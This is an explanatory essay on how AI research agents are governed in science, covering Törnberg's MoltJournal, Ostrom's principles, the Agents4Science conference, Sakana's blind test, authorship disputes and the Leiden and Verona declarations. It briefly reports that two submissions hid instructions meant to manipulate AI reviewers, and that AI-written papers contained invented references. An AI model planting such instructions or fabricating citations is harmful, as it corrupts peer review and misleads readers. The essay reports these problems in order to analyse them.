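Törnberg, at the University of Amsterdam, is more concerned with how a population of agents decides what to believe. Agents can produce papers far faster than people can review them, and a hundred copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Törnberg's main remedy is for the people or organisations that operate agents to earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them to submit papers. Reviewers would come from different operators and, where possible, different families of models, and would record their judgements before seeing anyone else's. Editors would keep their authority only while they performed well, and authors could appeal to someone independent.

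Törnberg would also separate admitting papers from ranking them, which journals usually do together. Reviewers would admit any paper whose evidence supported its claims, including replications and negative results, and the ranking would determine how much attention each paper got. The ranking depends on priorities, so outsiders have a stronger claim to a say in it than in admission, which concerns evidence.

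MoltJournal, which Törnberg designed and runs, applies several of these ideas, with a constitution that software can read and a public log of decisions. Törnberg reports no experiment with it, but proposes giving matched populations of agents the same models, tasks and resources and changing one rule between them, such as whether reviewing is compulsory. Researchers would measure the quality of the science separately from the agents' respect for human limits, because a rule could improve one and damage the other.

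Törnberg goes further than Asaria and colleagues on authority, arguing that people should decide the goals, priorities and acceptable risks, that agents should choose the methods, and that the people in charge must answer to those affected. Törnberg does not specify who would be in charge or how anyone could remove them. The proposed experiments could not settle these questions, since they can test whether agents keep to an objective but not whether the objective was legitimate.

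### Ostrom's principles, and who counts as affected

Both papers draw on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how fishers, farmers and foresters manage resources that anyone could overuse. In *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, Ostrom reports that no specific rule worked everywhere. The lasting systems shared more general features, which she summarised in eight design principles. In a later review of more than 100 studies, two-thirds of the studies confirmed that robust systems follow most of the principles and failed ones do not.

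Asaria and colleagues cite Ostrom only for the general point that communities can govern shared resources through their own institutions. Törnberg uses her work on membership, monitoring, sanctions and conflicts, and her distinction between everyday rules and rules about who may make them. Neither paper goes through her full list of design principles, but a rough comparison is possible.

| Ostrom's principle | Nearest match in the two designs |
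|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around users and resource | Research City's labs and single pool of credit |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits | Törnberg's charge for submissions, set by the reviewing they need |
| Most people affected can help make and change the rules | No procedure in either |
| Monitoring by users, or by people accountable to them | Research City's skeptics, MoltJournal's public log |
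| Penalties that start low and rise with repeated violations | No clear match |
| Quick, cheap ways to resolve conflicts | Törnberg's independent appeals |
| Government recognition of users' right to make rules | No clear match |
| Nested layers of governance | Research City's groups, labs and city |

The third principle matters most for participation. Törnberg's requirement that authority answer to those affected is weaker, because people can hold a ruler to account without helping to write the rules. Ostrom's experiments suggest that the difference matters in practice. Groups that talked face to face and chose their own system of fines earned 90% of the best possible return. In rural Colombia, villagers under an imposed limit with occasional inspections took more from a simulated forest than villagers who could talk to each other.

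It is less obvious who is affected when the workers are software. *Governance by Design* (2026) treats the boundary principle as a question of which agents are members. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines who belongs to the community that governs a shared dataset, model or supply of computing. Fishers deserve a say partly because they know the fishery and partly because they go hungry if it fails. An agent may be able to identify which review rules work badly, which is a reason to consult it, but it does not go hungry if it loses a grant. If every agent had a vote, anyone could also buy a majority by paying for more copies.

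Ostrom's reasoning therefore seems to support giving a say to people: researchers whose field fills up with machine-written papers, those who pay for the computing, those who might use the results, and those who bear the risks. Operators are easier to identify, but giving each operator a vote would exclude everyone who has no agents. The way OpenAI ran its tests harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in setting the rules for those tests.

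### Testing self-government on agents

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested whether agents benefit from making their own rules. Five agents shared a simulated fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needed seven units of fish a round to survive. In some runs they could write laws as short programs and pass them by majority vote. When fish were plentiful, no agent starved in 30 of 40 runs with self-governing groups, compared with 21 of 40 runs with groups that had no laws.

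The runs came in matched pairs, and the two groups had different outcomes in 15 pairs, of which self-government won 12. If laws made no difference, each of those pairs would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven in either direction would have probability

2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2^15 ≈ 0.035

But Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the p-value to 0.21, so the benefit could easily be chance. When fish were scarce, self-government made almost no difference. Agents often proposed laws that would remove a member to save the rest, then voted those laws down.

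The wording of the ballot had a much larger effect. Agents' approval rate for a law removing a member was 8% if the preview named the victim and 55% if the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Showing them the full program did not close the gap. If agents vote, whoever writes the summary may therefore hold much of the power. Framing also affects people, but agents that share a model may all be swayed in the same direction.

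### New infrastructure or reformed institutions

*OmniScientist* (2025) builds scientific institutions into the software. People and AI agents are both "participants" and can send each other the same kinds of messages. An agent can ask a person for a review or a decision, and the person's approval or rejection enters a permanent record. Every hypothesis, piece of code or result carries a ledger of who proposed, refined or approved it. This makes credit easier to trace, but someone still has to judge whether a small correction mattered more than a long draft.

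In *OmniScientist*, all messages pass through a central hub, which registers the participants and defines each project. The hub makes the record complete, but it also lets its operator control who can take part. The wider community participates through ScienceArena, where doctoral students and faculty members compare pairs of anonymous answers, much as on Ai2's SciArena. In votes on literature reviews, the number of citations was almost decisive, so a system that learned from those votes might add references without improving the review. *OmniScientist* presents the votes as guidance for designers, so the community's role is consultative.

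In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) instead propose reforming existing journals, funders and review boards. Some of these researchers built Denario, a system of agents that searches the literature, writes code and tests hypotheses. In one demonstration, Denario identified the hidden symmetries that keep certain theories of gravity mathematically sound. Jimenez and colleagues worry that such systems will flood journals with plausible errors, which later models will learn from, and that researchers who consult the same models will converge on the same methods.

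Jimenez and colleagues propose a machine-readable record of how agents contributed to each paper, along with code that others can rerun. Funders would support unusual methods and track how varied their portfolios are. Physical experiments started by an AI, irreversible interventions and the release of self-modifying agents would all need logged human permission. The Data Director's specification has a similar approval rule but leaves its builders to apply it. Jimenez and colleagues want review boards and the laboratories that agents use remotely to adopt their rule, and these bodies can refuse a developer.

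That independence is the main advantage of working through existing institutions, which also have members, procedures and some public accountability. But their capacity to review research is limited. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, agents produced notes, drafts and proofs in a few weeks that the researchers estimated would take them months to review in full. Jimenez and colleagues propose letting software check code, statistics and citations so that referees can concentrate on ideas. They concede that disclosure of AI use is still voluntary and impossible to enforce.

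Reform would not necessarily spread authority widely either. Editors, referees and grant panels are mostly specialists, and patients and taxpayers have little direct say in their decisions. Jimenez and colleagues leave open "who will be in the driver's seat", as do the other proposals. A mayor, a journal's founder, the operator of a hub or a panel of professors could keep agents under human control while excluding almost everyone else.

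## Agents4Science: a conference that tested rules for AI authors and reviewers

Jimenez and colleagues concede that journals cannot force authors to disclose what agents contributed. Agents4Science, an online conference held on 22 October 2025, required this disclosure for entry. Every paper needed an AI system as its main author, and AI systems wrote the first reviews.

Researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI organised the conference, and the Stanford computer scientist James Zou was one of the chairs. The eleven advisers included the chief editor of *Nature Biotechnology* and a programme chair of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Both were well placed to introduce rules that worked at Agents4Science to established journals and conferences.

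Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) explains why AI authorship was compulsory. Almost all journals and conferences refuse to list an AI system as an author, which gives researchers a reason to hide or play down its work. Requiring every paper to name an AI author removes that reason. The organisers wanted a "controlled and low-risk environment" in which to develop norms for attribution, verification and ethics. Science Media Centre Spain's *They are organising the first scientific conference with AI systems as authors* (2025) quotes a critic, Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney, who called the idea "at best, an amusing curiosity".

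### Reporting the AI's share of each stage

Agents4Science required the AI agent to do the work normally expected of a paper's sole first author. People could suggest ideas, check outputs and give feedback, but the agent had to write the code and text and make the figures. Papers that relied heavily on laboratory experiments done by people were out of scope.

Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, describe the disclosure rules and their results. Authors rated four stages of the work: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the results, and writing. For each stage they chose one of four categories:

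- **A:** people did at least 95% of the work.
- **B:** people did 50–95%.
- **C:** AI did 50–95%.
- **D:** AI did at least 95%.

The most common pattern was D at every stage. It accounted for 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers, and the organisers inferred that better work tended to involve people more. They may be right, but the difference could also be due to chance, because 14.9% is only about seven papers. If the committee had accepted papers at random, it would have accepted about eleven of these on average, and seven or fewer roughly one time in ten. The share with C or D at every stage was almost the same among all submissions (56.7%) and accepted papers (55.3%). People generally contributed more to the hypotheses and experimental design than to the analysis and writing.

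Bianchi and colleagues don't specify a unit for these percentages, and the choice of unit can change the category. In Sakana's Error Diffusion paper, people wrote about 16% of the final text, so a word count would put the writing in category C. But people used a few of those words to withdraw a claim of superiority, which may matter more to a reader than the other edits.

Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* explains that the conference also combined the letters into a total out of 12. If A counts as zero and D as three, a paper rated A, A, D, D and one rated B, B, C, C both get 6 points. The separate letters are more useful than the total because they show that people did nearly all the early work on the first paper and AI nearly all the rest, while people and AI shared every stage of the second.

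### False references and other errors

The conference received 315 submissions, of which 62 were incomplete. The committee accepted 48 of the remaining 253, or 19%. The human co-authors represented 28 countries, and most of those who gave an affiliation were academics. Almost two-thirds of the papers were about AI and machine learning, while mathematics, the next largest field, had 15. The results are therefore most informative about a field where experiments run on a computer and the authors know the models' weaknesses.

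The organisers' software searched the web for every reference and flagged those it could not match. In 142 papers (56%), it flagged at least one reference. Some of these may have been real works that the search missed, but authors also complained of invented references. They also reported faulty code, overclaimed results and ideas that rarely went beyond the templates they had supplied.

Newer systems make far fewer errors of this kind. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system whose papers contained 1,814 references, all of which existed. But a real reference may not support the claim it is cited for, as happened in the Error Diffusion draft. A norm that only required authors to confirm that their references exist would therefore already be too weak.

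### How the AI reviewers compared with people

Three models scored every complete paper from 1 to 6. The organisers had earlier adjusted the models' shared instructions, which brought their scores closer to human scores on past ICLR papers. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4.0 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers then weighed the AI and human reviews and made the final decisions.

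| AI reviewer | Average score | Average distance from the human expert's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Every paper had the same three reviewers, so a harsh or lenient reviewer did not in itself favour any paper, but it did affect how many papers reached the human experts. Gemini's average score was above the threshold and GPT-5's was far below it, so replacing Gemini with a second harsh reviewer would probably have sent the experts far fewer papers.

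Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that its authors had shown only their positive results. But the AI reviewers did find real mistakes. One noticed that a paper gave the same statistic as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. In another case, all three noticed that the abstract did not match the results.

GPT-5's average distance of 0.91 is hard to judge because only one person scored each paper, and two experts might have differed by as much. No expert reviewed the 174 papers that fell below the threshold, so nobody knows how many good papers the AI reviewers rejected. Having experts review a random sample of the 174 would have given an estimate.

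Yamada and colleagues offer some evidence on this. They compared their automated reviewer's verdicts with ICLR's decisions and found a balanced accuracy of 66%, the same as for human reviewers in an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, another leading conference. Balanced accuracy averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer would also accept and the share of rejected papers that it would also reject.

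Automated reviewer: (83% + 48%) / 2 ≈ 66%

Human reviewers: (48% + 83%) / 2 ≈ 66%

The automated and human reviewers match on average but make opposite errors. The automated reviewer would have accepted about half of the papers that ICLR rejected, whereas the human reviewers would have rejected about half of those it accepted. A lenient reviewer is acceptable as a first filter if people read the papers it passes, but on its own it would let in a great many weak ones.

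Three AI reviewers provide fewer independent opinions than three people because their points overlap more. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed individual criticisms that AI and human reviewers had made of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21.0% of their points, compared with 3.1% for pairs of people. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect points than the best human reviewer, although their correct points were more often significant and well supported. Conferences may still use AI reviewers because there are so many papers to review. AAAI-26, another AI conference, ran AI reviews on all 22,977 submissions to its main track.

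Authors can also try to exploit AI reviewers in new ways. Two Agents4Science submissions contained instructions meant to manipulate the reviewing models, and the organisers' software caught both. Practising on an AI reviewer is a legitimate way to get better ratings from one. Nam and colleagues built simulated peer review into their system, and AI reviewers then rated its papers above the average for papers accepted at leading conferences, though the practice may partly explain those ratings. The system also beat the best human methods on 86 of 107 research problems, which is stronger evidence of its ability because anyone can rerun the code.

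Zou has also tested AI in a more modest role, giving human reviewers AI feedback on about 20,000 reviews in a randomised experiment (Stanford University, 2026). Zou says in Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* that the feedback improved the reviews and that people should still make the final decisions.

### Sakana's blind test

Agents4Science could not show how its papers compared with human work under blind review, because everyone knew that AI had written them. Sakana AI's earlier test was better suited to that question. Sakana AI submitted three AI-written papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on the limitations of deep learning, where they were among the 43 that reviewers considered. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones.

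The team obtained permission from ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers, and approval from the University of British Columbia's ethics board. It submitted only three papers to avoid overburdening the reviewers, according to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025). This limit mattered because the reviewers were spending time on papers that the team had already decided to withdraw.

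One paper, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. The other two scored too low to be accepted. The organisers said that they would very likely have accepted the first paper, but it was withdrawn before the final stage of review, when they could still have rejected it. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Sakana's own researchers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

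The agents wrote every word, but people selected the most promising outputs at each stage and chose which papers to submit. The test showed that the system could produce a paper of workshop standard, but not how often it would do so without human selection. The test also couldn't evaluate disclosure rules, because reviewers couldn't know which papers were AI-written.

### Whether an agent can be an author

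The argument over authorship began in the winter of 2022–2023, when some researchers listed ChatGPT as an author. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* describes an emerging consensus that researchers may use AI to prepare papers if they disclose it. Most journals now refuse to list AI systems as authors, and mathematicians have since written their own rules about credit.

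In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) defend the ban. They argue that an author must be able to answer for the work, which includes correcting errors and accepting blame for misconduct. In their view, only a moral agent can do this, meaning someone who understands a duty and is motivated to fulfil it. They compare a research agent to a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop, where the parent is responsible for the damage the child caused. They also argue that an agent can't give valid consent to publication. They accept that future systems might become moral agents, but see too little evidence that current ones are.

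Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, replies that many human authors fail the same test. In a large medical study, a data analyst may barely understand the hypothesis, and sometimes nobody can vouch for the whole paper. Levy sees three options for journals. They could drop responsibility as a condition, in which case AI systems might already qualify as authors. They could apply it strictly and deny many people authorship. Or they could require each author to answer only for their own contribution.

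The third option would change current practice least, and Levy agrees that it would still exclude AI systems. Levy's objection is therefore a good reason to rewrite the rule for people, but it does little to justify admitting agents.

A harder problem arises when an agent does almost everything and no person has contributed enough to qualify as an author. Resnik and colleagues would require people to contribute more, preferably from the start, or at least to audit the data or repeat an experiment. That would take up some of the time the agent had saved, and some people might do just enough to earn a byline. But without the requirement, readers would have nobody to question, and Resnik and colleagues consider it worth the lost efficiency.

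The best argument for listing agents as authors is that it makes their work visible. Vidal and Monperrus (2026), in *AICID*, describe Project Rachel, an AI identity that published more than a dozen papers, gathered citations and received a journal editor's invitation to review a paper. They propose giving each AI contributor a public identifier that records its model and version and links it to a human operator. Resnik and colleagues suggest a similar identifier, but compare it to the serial number on a microscope. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* likewise recommends stating what the machine contributed, but listing only people as authors.

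Visibility therefore doesn't depend on authorship, and both sides could accept an identifier. Vidal and Monperrus also expect the identifier to make disclosure enforceable. That seems optimistic, since an operator who wants to hide an agent can leave the field blank.

Disclosure also doesn't settle who is responsible. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) points out that a record of AI involvement cannot determine who understands and endorses the resulting judgements. A "D" for data analysis means that AI did nearly all of it, but doesn't show which co-author checked it. Adding a name beside each letter would be a simple way to apply Levy's third option.

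### What a voluntary trial can teach

The disclosure figures depend on the authors' honesty. Authors at Agents4Science had a reason to overstate what AI did, because papers that were mostly human work did not qualify. At an ordinary journal, authors have a reason to understate it, because disclosure could hurt their chances of acceptance. Even if authors answered honestly at Agents4Science, they might not do so at such a journal.

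*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends keeping prompts, model versions, execution logs and records of human changes. A conference could check the reported letters against these records for a random sample of papers, which would also show whether different authors use the categories in the same way.

The entrants were also unrepresentative. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) explains that the developers of one research agent submitted a paper to get feedback from the AI reviewers. People like them are probably more enthusiastic about automation than most scientists, so the 23.3% figure is not a reliable estimate of how much research AI does elsewhere. The trial also cannot establish that human involvement improves papers, since more skilled researchers may have chosen to stay more involved.

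A voluntary trial is better at exposing practical problems, such as undefined percentages, an overly generous reviewer and attempts at manipulation. Because the organisers published the rejected papers and all the reviews, others can study what went wrong. *Science or Slop?* (2026) reused 247 of the submissions and paired each with a human-written paper, a comparison the conference had not made. Close matches were hard to find outside machine learning, so 62 of the pairs were looser.

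Participants had little say in the rules. The organisers designed the checklist, chose the reviewing models and made the final decisions, and authors could not respond to reviews. The organisers later recommended that journals adopt a similar checklist, but in their report they name no journal that has agreed to do so.

Agents4Science appears to have been held only once, and its website listed no second edition in August 2026. Its clearest influence is on a separate event, the Conference for AI Scientists (CAISc), which the Indian research group Lossfunk and the university BITS Pilani planned for July 2026. CAISc's *Conference For AI Scientists* (2026) credits Agents4Science as its inspiration.

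CAISc's *Call For Papers* (2026) changed several of the rules. Authors must specify where and how people intervened, as well as what the AI did. One of the two tracks is for problems whose solutions software can verify, but human experts make the final evaluation in both. A paper with a human main author can also qualify if AI gave substantial support throughout the work, so authors have less reason to exaggerate the AI's share.

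## The Leiden Declaration: a discipline sets rules for the use of AI

In 2026 a group of mathematicians proposed research norms for their whole discipline in the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics. It covers how mathematicians should use AI, who should get the credit, and how institutions and companies should behave. The group had no power to enforce these norms, whereas Agents4Science could make its rules compulsory because entry was voluntary.

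### Who wrote it

The declaration began at a conference at Leiden University's Lorentz Center in September 2025. The roughly 60 attendees, from 10 countries, included mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists (Leiden Declaration, 2026). *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) reports that many of them came worried about the growing number of proofs written partly or entirely by AI. They decided to draft a joint statement, modelled on earlier ones about open science and data management.

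A working group of 16, convened by Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology, spent eight months on the text. All work at universities in Europe or the United States, six of them in the Netherlands. Michael Harris, a Columbia University mathematician in the group, wrote on the blog Silicon Reckoner that its members had very different relations to AI and discussed several options for the declaration's scope at length. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist of AI at Leiden University, told Sloman that no other text so short had involved so much debate.

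Other mathematicians commented on an early draft. The published text acknowledges them but doesn't record what their comments changed, so outside influence is harder to trace here than in the Research Data Alliance's log.

The group published the declaration on 2 June 2026 with more than 130 signatures, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*. The Leiden Declaration's *Signatories* page now lists at least 4,487 signers, including doctoral students and people in industry. The International Mathematical Union (IMU), the discipline's main global organisation, endorsed the declaration, and the European Mathematical Society welcomed it.

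### What mathematicians should do

Eleven recommendations address individual mathematicians. The most concrete is that every paper should have a section disclosing the tools and computing resources used. The tools include language models, proof assistants (programs that check a proof step by step) and other mathematical software. Reviewers who use AI should follow the publisher's rules, explain how they used it and take responsibility for any significant recommendation.

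Only human authors are responsible for the correctness of a paper's arguments and citations. Because language models often reproduce ideas without naming their source, authors should actively look for the people whose work made a result possible, and say so in the paper if they can't find them. Finding these people is harder than confirming that references exist, a check that many papers at Agents4Science failed, because software can only check the references a paper includes.

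To make reviewing easier, authors should give precise references and, where feasible, formal proofs that a computer can check. They should also share data and software openly. The most disputed recommendation is that they should credit only people.

The other recommendations concern what mathematicians do beyond writing papers. Mathematicians should explain AI-assisted results to the public, keep up with what the tools can do, and welcome newcomers from other disciplines. Before choosing a tool, they should consider whether its developer respects the declaration's values and whether a smaller or non-proprietary system would do, even if that delays the result. They should also weigh the ethical consequences of their research and withdraw from harmful work.

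### What societies, funders and companies should do

The working group wants professional societies to lead on journal policy, including rules on disclosure, attribution and authorship, and the declaration has no separate section for journals. For results from automated methods, these policies might require a human description of the central argument, a formal check, or outside review before submission. The group also wants societies to insist on peer-reviewed publication, with press releases and blog posts used only to supplement it.

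Societies should draft licences that let authors keep their papers out of training data, and build enough expertise to respond when someone claims a major result by unconventional means. Researchers who work with companies should have access to lawyers, because the company usually has the stronger bargaining position. Funders should consider the declaration's values when they assess collaborations with companies, and support laboratories for automated mathematics that do not depend on industry. Governments should protect authors' rights, consult experts instead of relying on press releases, regulate the AI industry and pay for public computing.

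The passage on companies is the weakest. The working group concedes that mathematicians have a role in universities and public policy but "no comparable role" in corporate decisions. It calls on collaborations between mathematicians and industry to meet the same standards as everyone else and to let employees and contributors speak openly about company policy.

The working group also explains why companies are interested in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof without human help, so a developer can generate huge numbers of problems, check the model's answers automatically and use the results as training feedback. Many developers hope that the skills learned this way will carry over to general reasoning. The working group objects that the resulting models may be used for purposes such as warfare or mass surveillance, which the mathematicians whose work helped train them never agreed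 to.

### Why the credit should go to people

Resnik and colleagues would deny authorship to AI agents because they cannot answer for their work. The working group also ties credit to responsibility, but it adds two reasons that depend less on the nature of these agents.

A result produced by AI rests on the work of many people. A model learns from published mathematics, so naming it as the author can hide the contributions of the mathematicians whose ideas it combined. Harris writes on Silicon Reckoner that he heard of a missing citation in the first problem of a set of ten results that OpenAI published, which may be an example.

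The other reason concerns careers, since mathematicians use credit to decide whom to hire and fund. If credit goes to results that machines can produce, people who lack access to the best models or refuse to use them will fall behind, however good their own work is.

Harris treats this as a choice about how to organise the discipline. In Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, he calls the position a political statement, not a logical consequence of the concept of an author. This makes it easier to defend against the objection that an AI system really did produce the proof, because someone can accept this and still think that a byline should name the people who are responsible for the proof.

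OpenAI disagreed when it released the ten results. The company wrote that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI "would misrepresent both the system's contribution and the nature of genuine human intellectual work". Its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and formal proofs, and the company took responsibility for their correctness. One of the declaration's authors complained to Harris that OpenAI was taking "all responsibility and no credit", a move the author considered clever and extremely political.

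OpenAI's argument has some merit, because the declaration also calls for honest disclosure. If a machine produced every idea in a proof, a paper that lists only people as authors is misleading unless its disclosure section is very clear. Under the declaration, the byline names the people and the disclosure describes the machine's contribution. That works for a specialist who reads the paper, but less well for a hiring committee that reads only a list of publications.

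Two readers of Harris's blog suggested other solutions. One would let an AI system be a co-author if a person took responsibility for everything in the paper. The other would let a company take credit for its software's successes only if it also accepted liability for the harm the software causes.

### How companies sign their papers

Company practice differed from the declaration before it was published. In February 2026, a physics paper listed Kevin Weil of OpenAI as an author "on behalf of" ChatGPT (Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, *What does generative AI mean for science?*). In May, OpenAI was the only listed author of its paper on the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the whole company had contributed, so it would be wrong to single out the people who prompted the model and checked the proof. Computational Complexity's *Authorship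 in the AI Age* (2026) accepts this reasoning for that paper but predicts that other cases will be difficult.

Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that OpenAI has continued to sign papers as a company, while Anthropic has listed its model Claude as an author. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) would accept neither, because its rules require each author to be an identifiable human being and do not allow collective authorship. Harris points out that OpenAI would have to name people to publish its results in an ACM journal.

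*What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November as work done with Claude. The announcement consisted of four pages on Alpöge's own website and 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Anyone could therefore check the result at once, which answers one of the working group's main worries about claims made outside journals. It does less to help people understand why the theorem is true, which is another of the group's aims.

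### Whether more authors disclose their use of AI

Disclosure has become much more common since the declaration. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026) found that the share of preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August. In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Quanta Magazine reported that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed an AI contribution.

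Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, read all 152 papers that appeared in classical analysis and representation theory during one week in September (De Bie, 2026, *On AI statements in mathematics papers*). Of these, 53 reported using AI for the mathematics, eight reported using it only for tasks such as language or figures, and six stated that the authors had used none. The other 85, or 56%, had no statement about AI use.

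It isn't clear how much of the increase reflects a change in norms, because the share of papers that disclose AI use depends on both how many use AI and how many of those disclose it. That share rose about sixfold between April and August. If AI use doubled over that period, the disclosure rate among users must have roughly tripled, but if use rose sixfold, the rate didn't change. We can't tell how much each contributed, because nobody knows how many of the 85 papers without a statement involved AI use. De Bie therefore asks authors to state explicitly when they used none.

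The declaration is also only one of several possible causes. Models became far more useful to mathematicians over the same months. Disclosure policies were already widespread. In *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge*, He and Bu (2025) found that 70% of 5,114 journals had AI policies, most of which required disclosure. The use of AI writing tools rose sharply anyway. This suggests that a written policy has little effect on how people work, though it doesn't mean authors broke the rules, since disclosure policies permit use.

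The preprint server arXiv, where mathematicians post most of their papers, gives authors a stronger incentive. It can suspend them for a year if they submit unchecked AI output, and an invented reference can be enough evidence, CERN Courier (2026) reports. After the suspension, arXiv will post an author's papers only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them, according to The Aperiodical. The rule penalizes failing to check AI output, not failing to disclose it, but it gives authors a practical reason to take responsibility for what a model wrote.

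Publishers are also tightening their rules. Springer told the editorial board on which De Bie serves that it would require AI statements in all new submissions by the end of 2026. De Bie's account of that decision does not mention the Leiden Declaration. The societies have welcomed the declaration, but a journal rule that cited it would be much better evidence of its influence. In late October, Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, was still urging journals and conferences to make detailed disclosure mandatory.

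The effect of personal contact was easier to trace. De Bie wrote to the authors about all 152 papers, thanking those who had included a statement and asking the others to add one. De Bie received 33 replies, and several authors promised to add a statement in their next revision. Some refused to name the model they had used, so even authors who accept the norm can disagree about how much it requires.

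### The Verona Declaration and epistemic control

On 10 November 2026, computing researchers published their own declaration, the *Verona Declaration on the Use of Generative AI in Computing Research* (Zerbato, 2026). Zerbato presents it as version 1.0 of a "living declaration". Each version stays fixed so that people can cite it, but anyone can comment on the text and propose improvements.

A revisable declaration suits a subject that changes every month. The Leiden text reflects the state of AI in May 2026, before most of the year's major AI proofs. But revisions make signatures harder to interpret, because someone who signed version 1.0 may not agree with version 2.0. Inviting comments is also only consultation unless commenters get a vote on the next version.

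The central idea of the Verona Declaration is epistemic control. Researchers have it if they keep the "understanding and judgment needed to direct and critically assess" their own research. They must be able to justify their claims, assess the evidence, explain the methods and stand behind the conclusions, not just approve a system's output. Suppose an agent writes a simulation and analyses its results. A researcher has epistemic control if they can explain why the analysis fits the question and would notice an implausible result, but not if they can only confirm that the program ran without errors.

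Researchers may therefore delegate a task only if they can still take meaningful responsibility for it. The amount of acceptable science then depends on how much people can scrutinise, however fast the agents work. Institutions must likewise keep decisions about peer review, funding, hiring and publication under meaningful human authority.

Computer-checked proofs are a difficult case for this idea. Reading Alpöge's 17 million lines at one line per second would take 197 days without a break. Lean can establish that the proof is correct, but a person who relies on it entirely has not assessed the argument. The Verona Declaration does not specify how much understanding is enough. In mathematics, the Leiden group's proposal for a human description of the central argument would be one workable standard.

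The two declarations also differ on disclosure and industry. The Leiden group wants authors to disclose all their tools, whereas the Verona text calls for disclosure in proportion to AI's influence on the scientific claims. The Verona approach would spare authors from reporting every sentence that AI corrected, but it lets them judge what was important. If an AI system forms part of the evidence, authors should report it like any other research instrument.

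Much of the Leiden Declaration is meant to protect mathematicians from companies whose systems they do not control. The Verona Declaration addresses a community that builds and uses these systems, in universities and in industry. Its signatories therefore have a duty to design systems that record where results come from and allow people to inspect them. They can do this in their own work, while most mathematicians cannot. They also have more to lose from strict rules, which may be one reason the Verona Declaration does not prohibit any use of AI outright.

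### Mathematicians who want faster progress

Some mathematicians question the premise that the discipline needs protection. András Juhász of the University of Oxford shares the widespread fear for jobs, but argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should not preserve unsolved problems to protect a familiar way of working. He thinks the aim should be to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people, AI or both make the discoveries. Clark Barwick of the University of Edinburgh takes a different view, writing in a comment on the Leiden Declaration's list of signatories that the goal is human understanding, whatever the tools.

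These positions overlap, since Juhász also wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics. They would conflict most over a correct proof that nobody understands. Juhász could welcome it as an addition to public knowledge, while Barwick would probably regard it as unfinished.

Najib Idrissi of Université Paris Cité sees no good reason to let a machine prove a lemma but not the main theorem. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes asking two or three other models to look for mistakes in a promising argument, then personally reading it critically. This is consistent with the declaration, which doesn't limit how much of a proof AI may write. Though enthusiastic about the tools, Idrissi is also extremely concerned about AI's environmental, economic and political consequences.

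### What the signatures can and cannot do

At least 4,487 people signed the Leiden Declaration, but the list of signatures doesn't show how many read it and declined. Despite the thousands of signatures, Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* finds little consensus among working mathematicians about who should get the credit when a machine contributes to a discovery.

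A signature also covers the whole text, from open data to the regulation of the AI industry. Harris reports that several mathematicians did not sign because they thought an AI system could sometimes deserve authorship. Some of them may support every other recommendation. The Research Data Alliance's survey was much smaller, but it let people rate each option separately, so the organisers could see which ones were unpopular. A similar survey of a random sample of mathematicians would show which of the declaration's recommendations the discipline accepts.

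In the working group's defence, it never presented the signatures as a vote. It invited professional organisations to endorse the text and add their own provisions, and many research norms began with a small group writing down what others already believed. In September, 25 Fields medallists issued their own statement and also invited others to sign, and Tao (2026) compared this to the Leiden Declaration. The IMU's endorsement gives the declaration institutional support, but we can't infer from it how individual mathematicians would vote.

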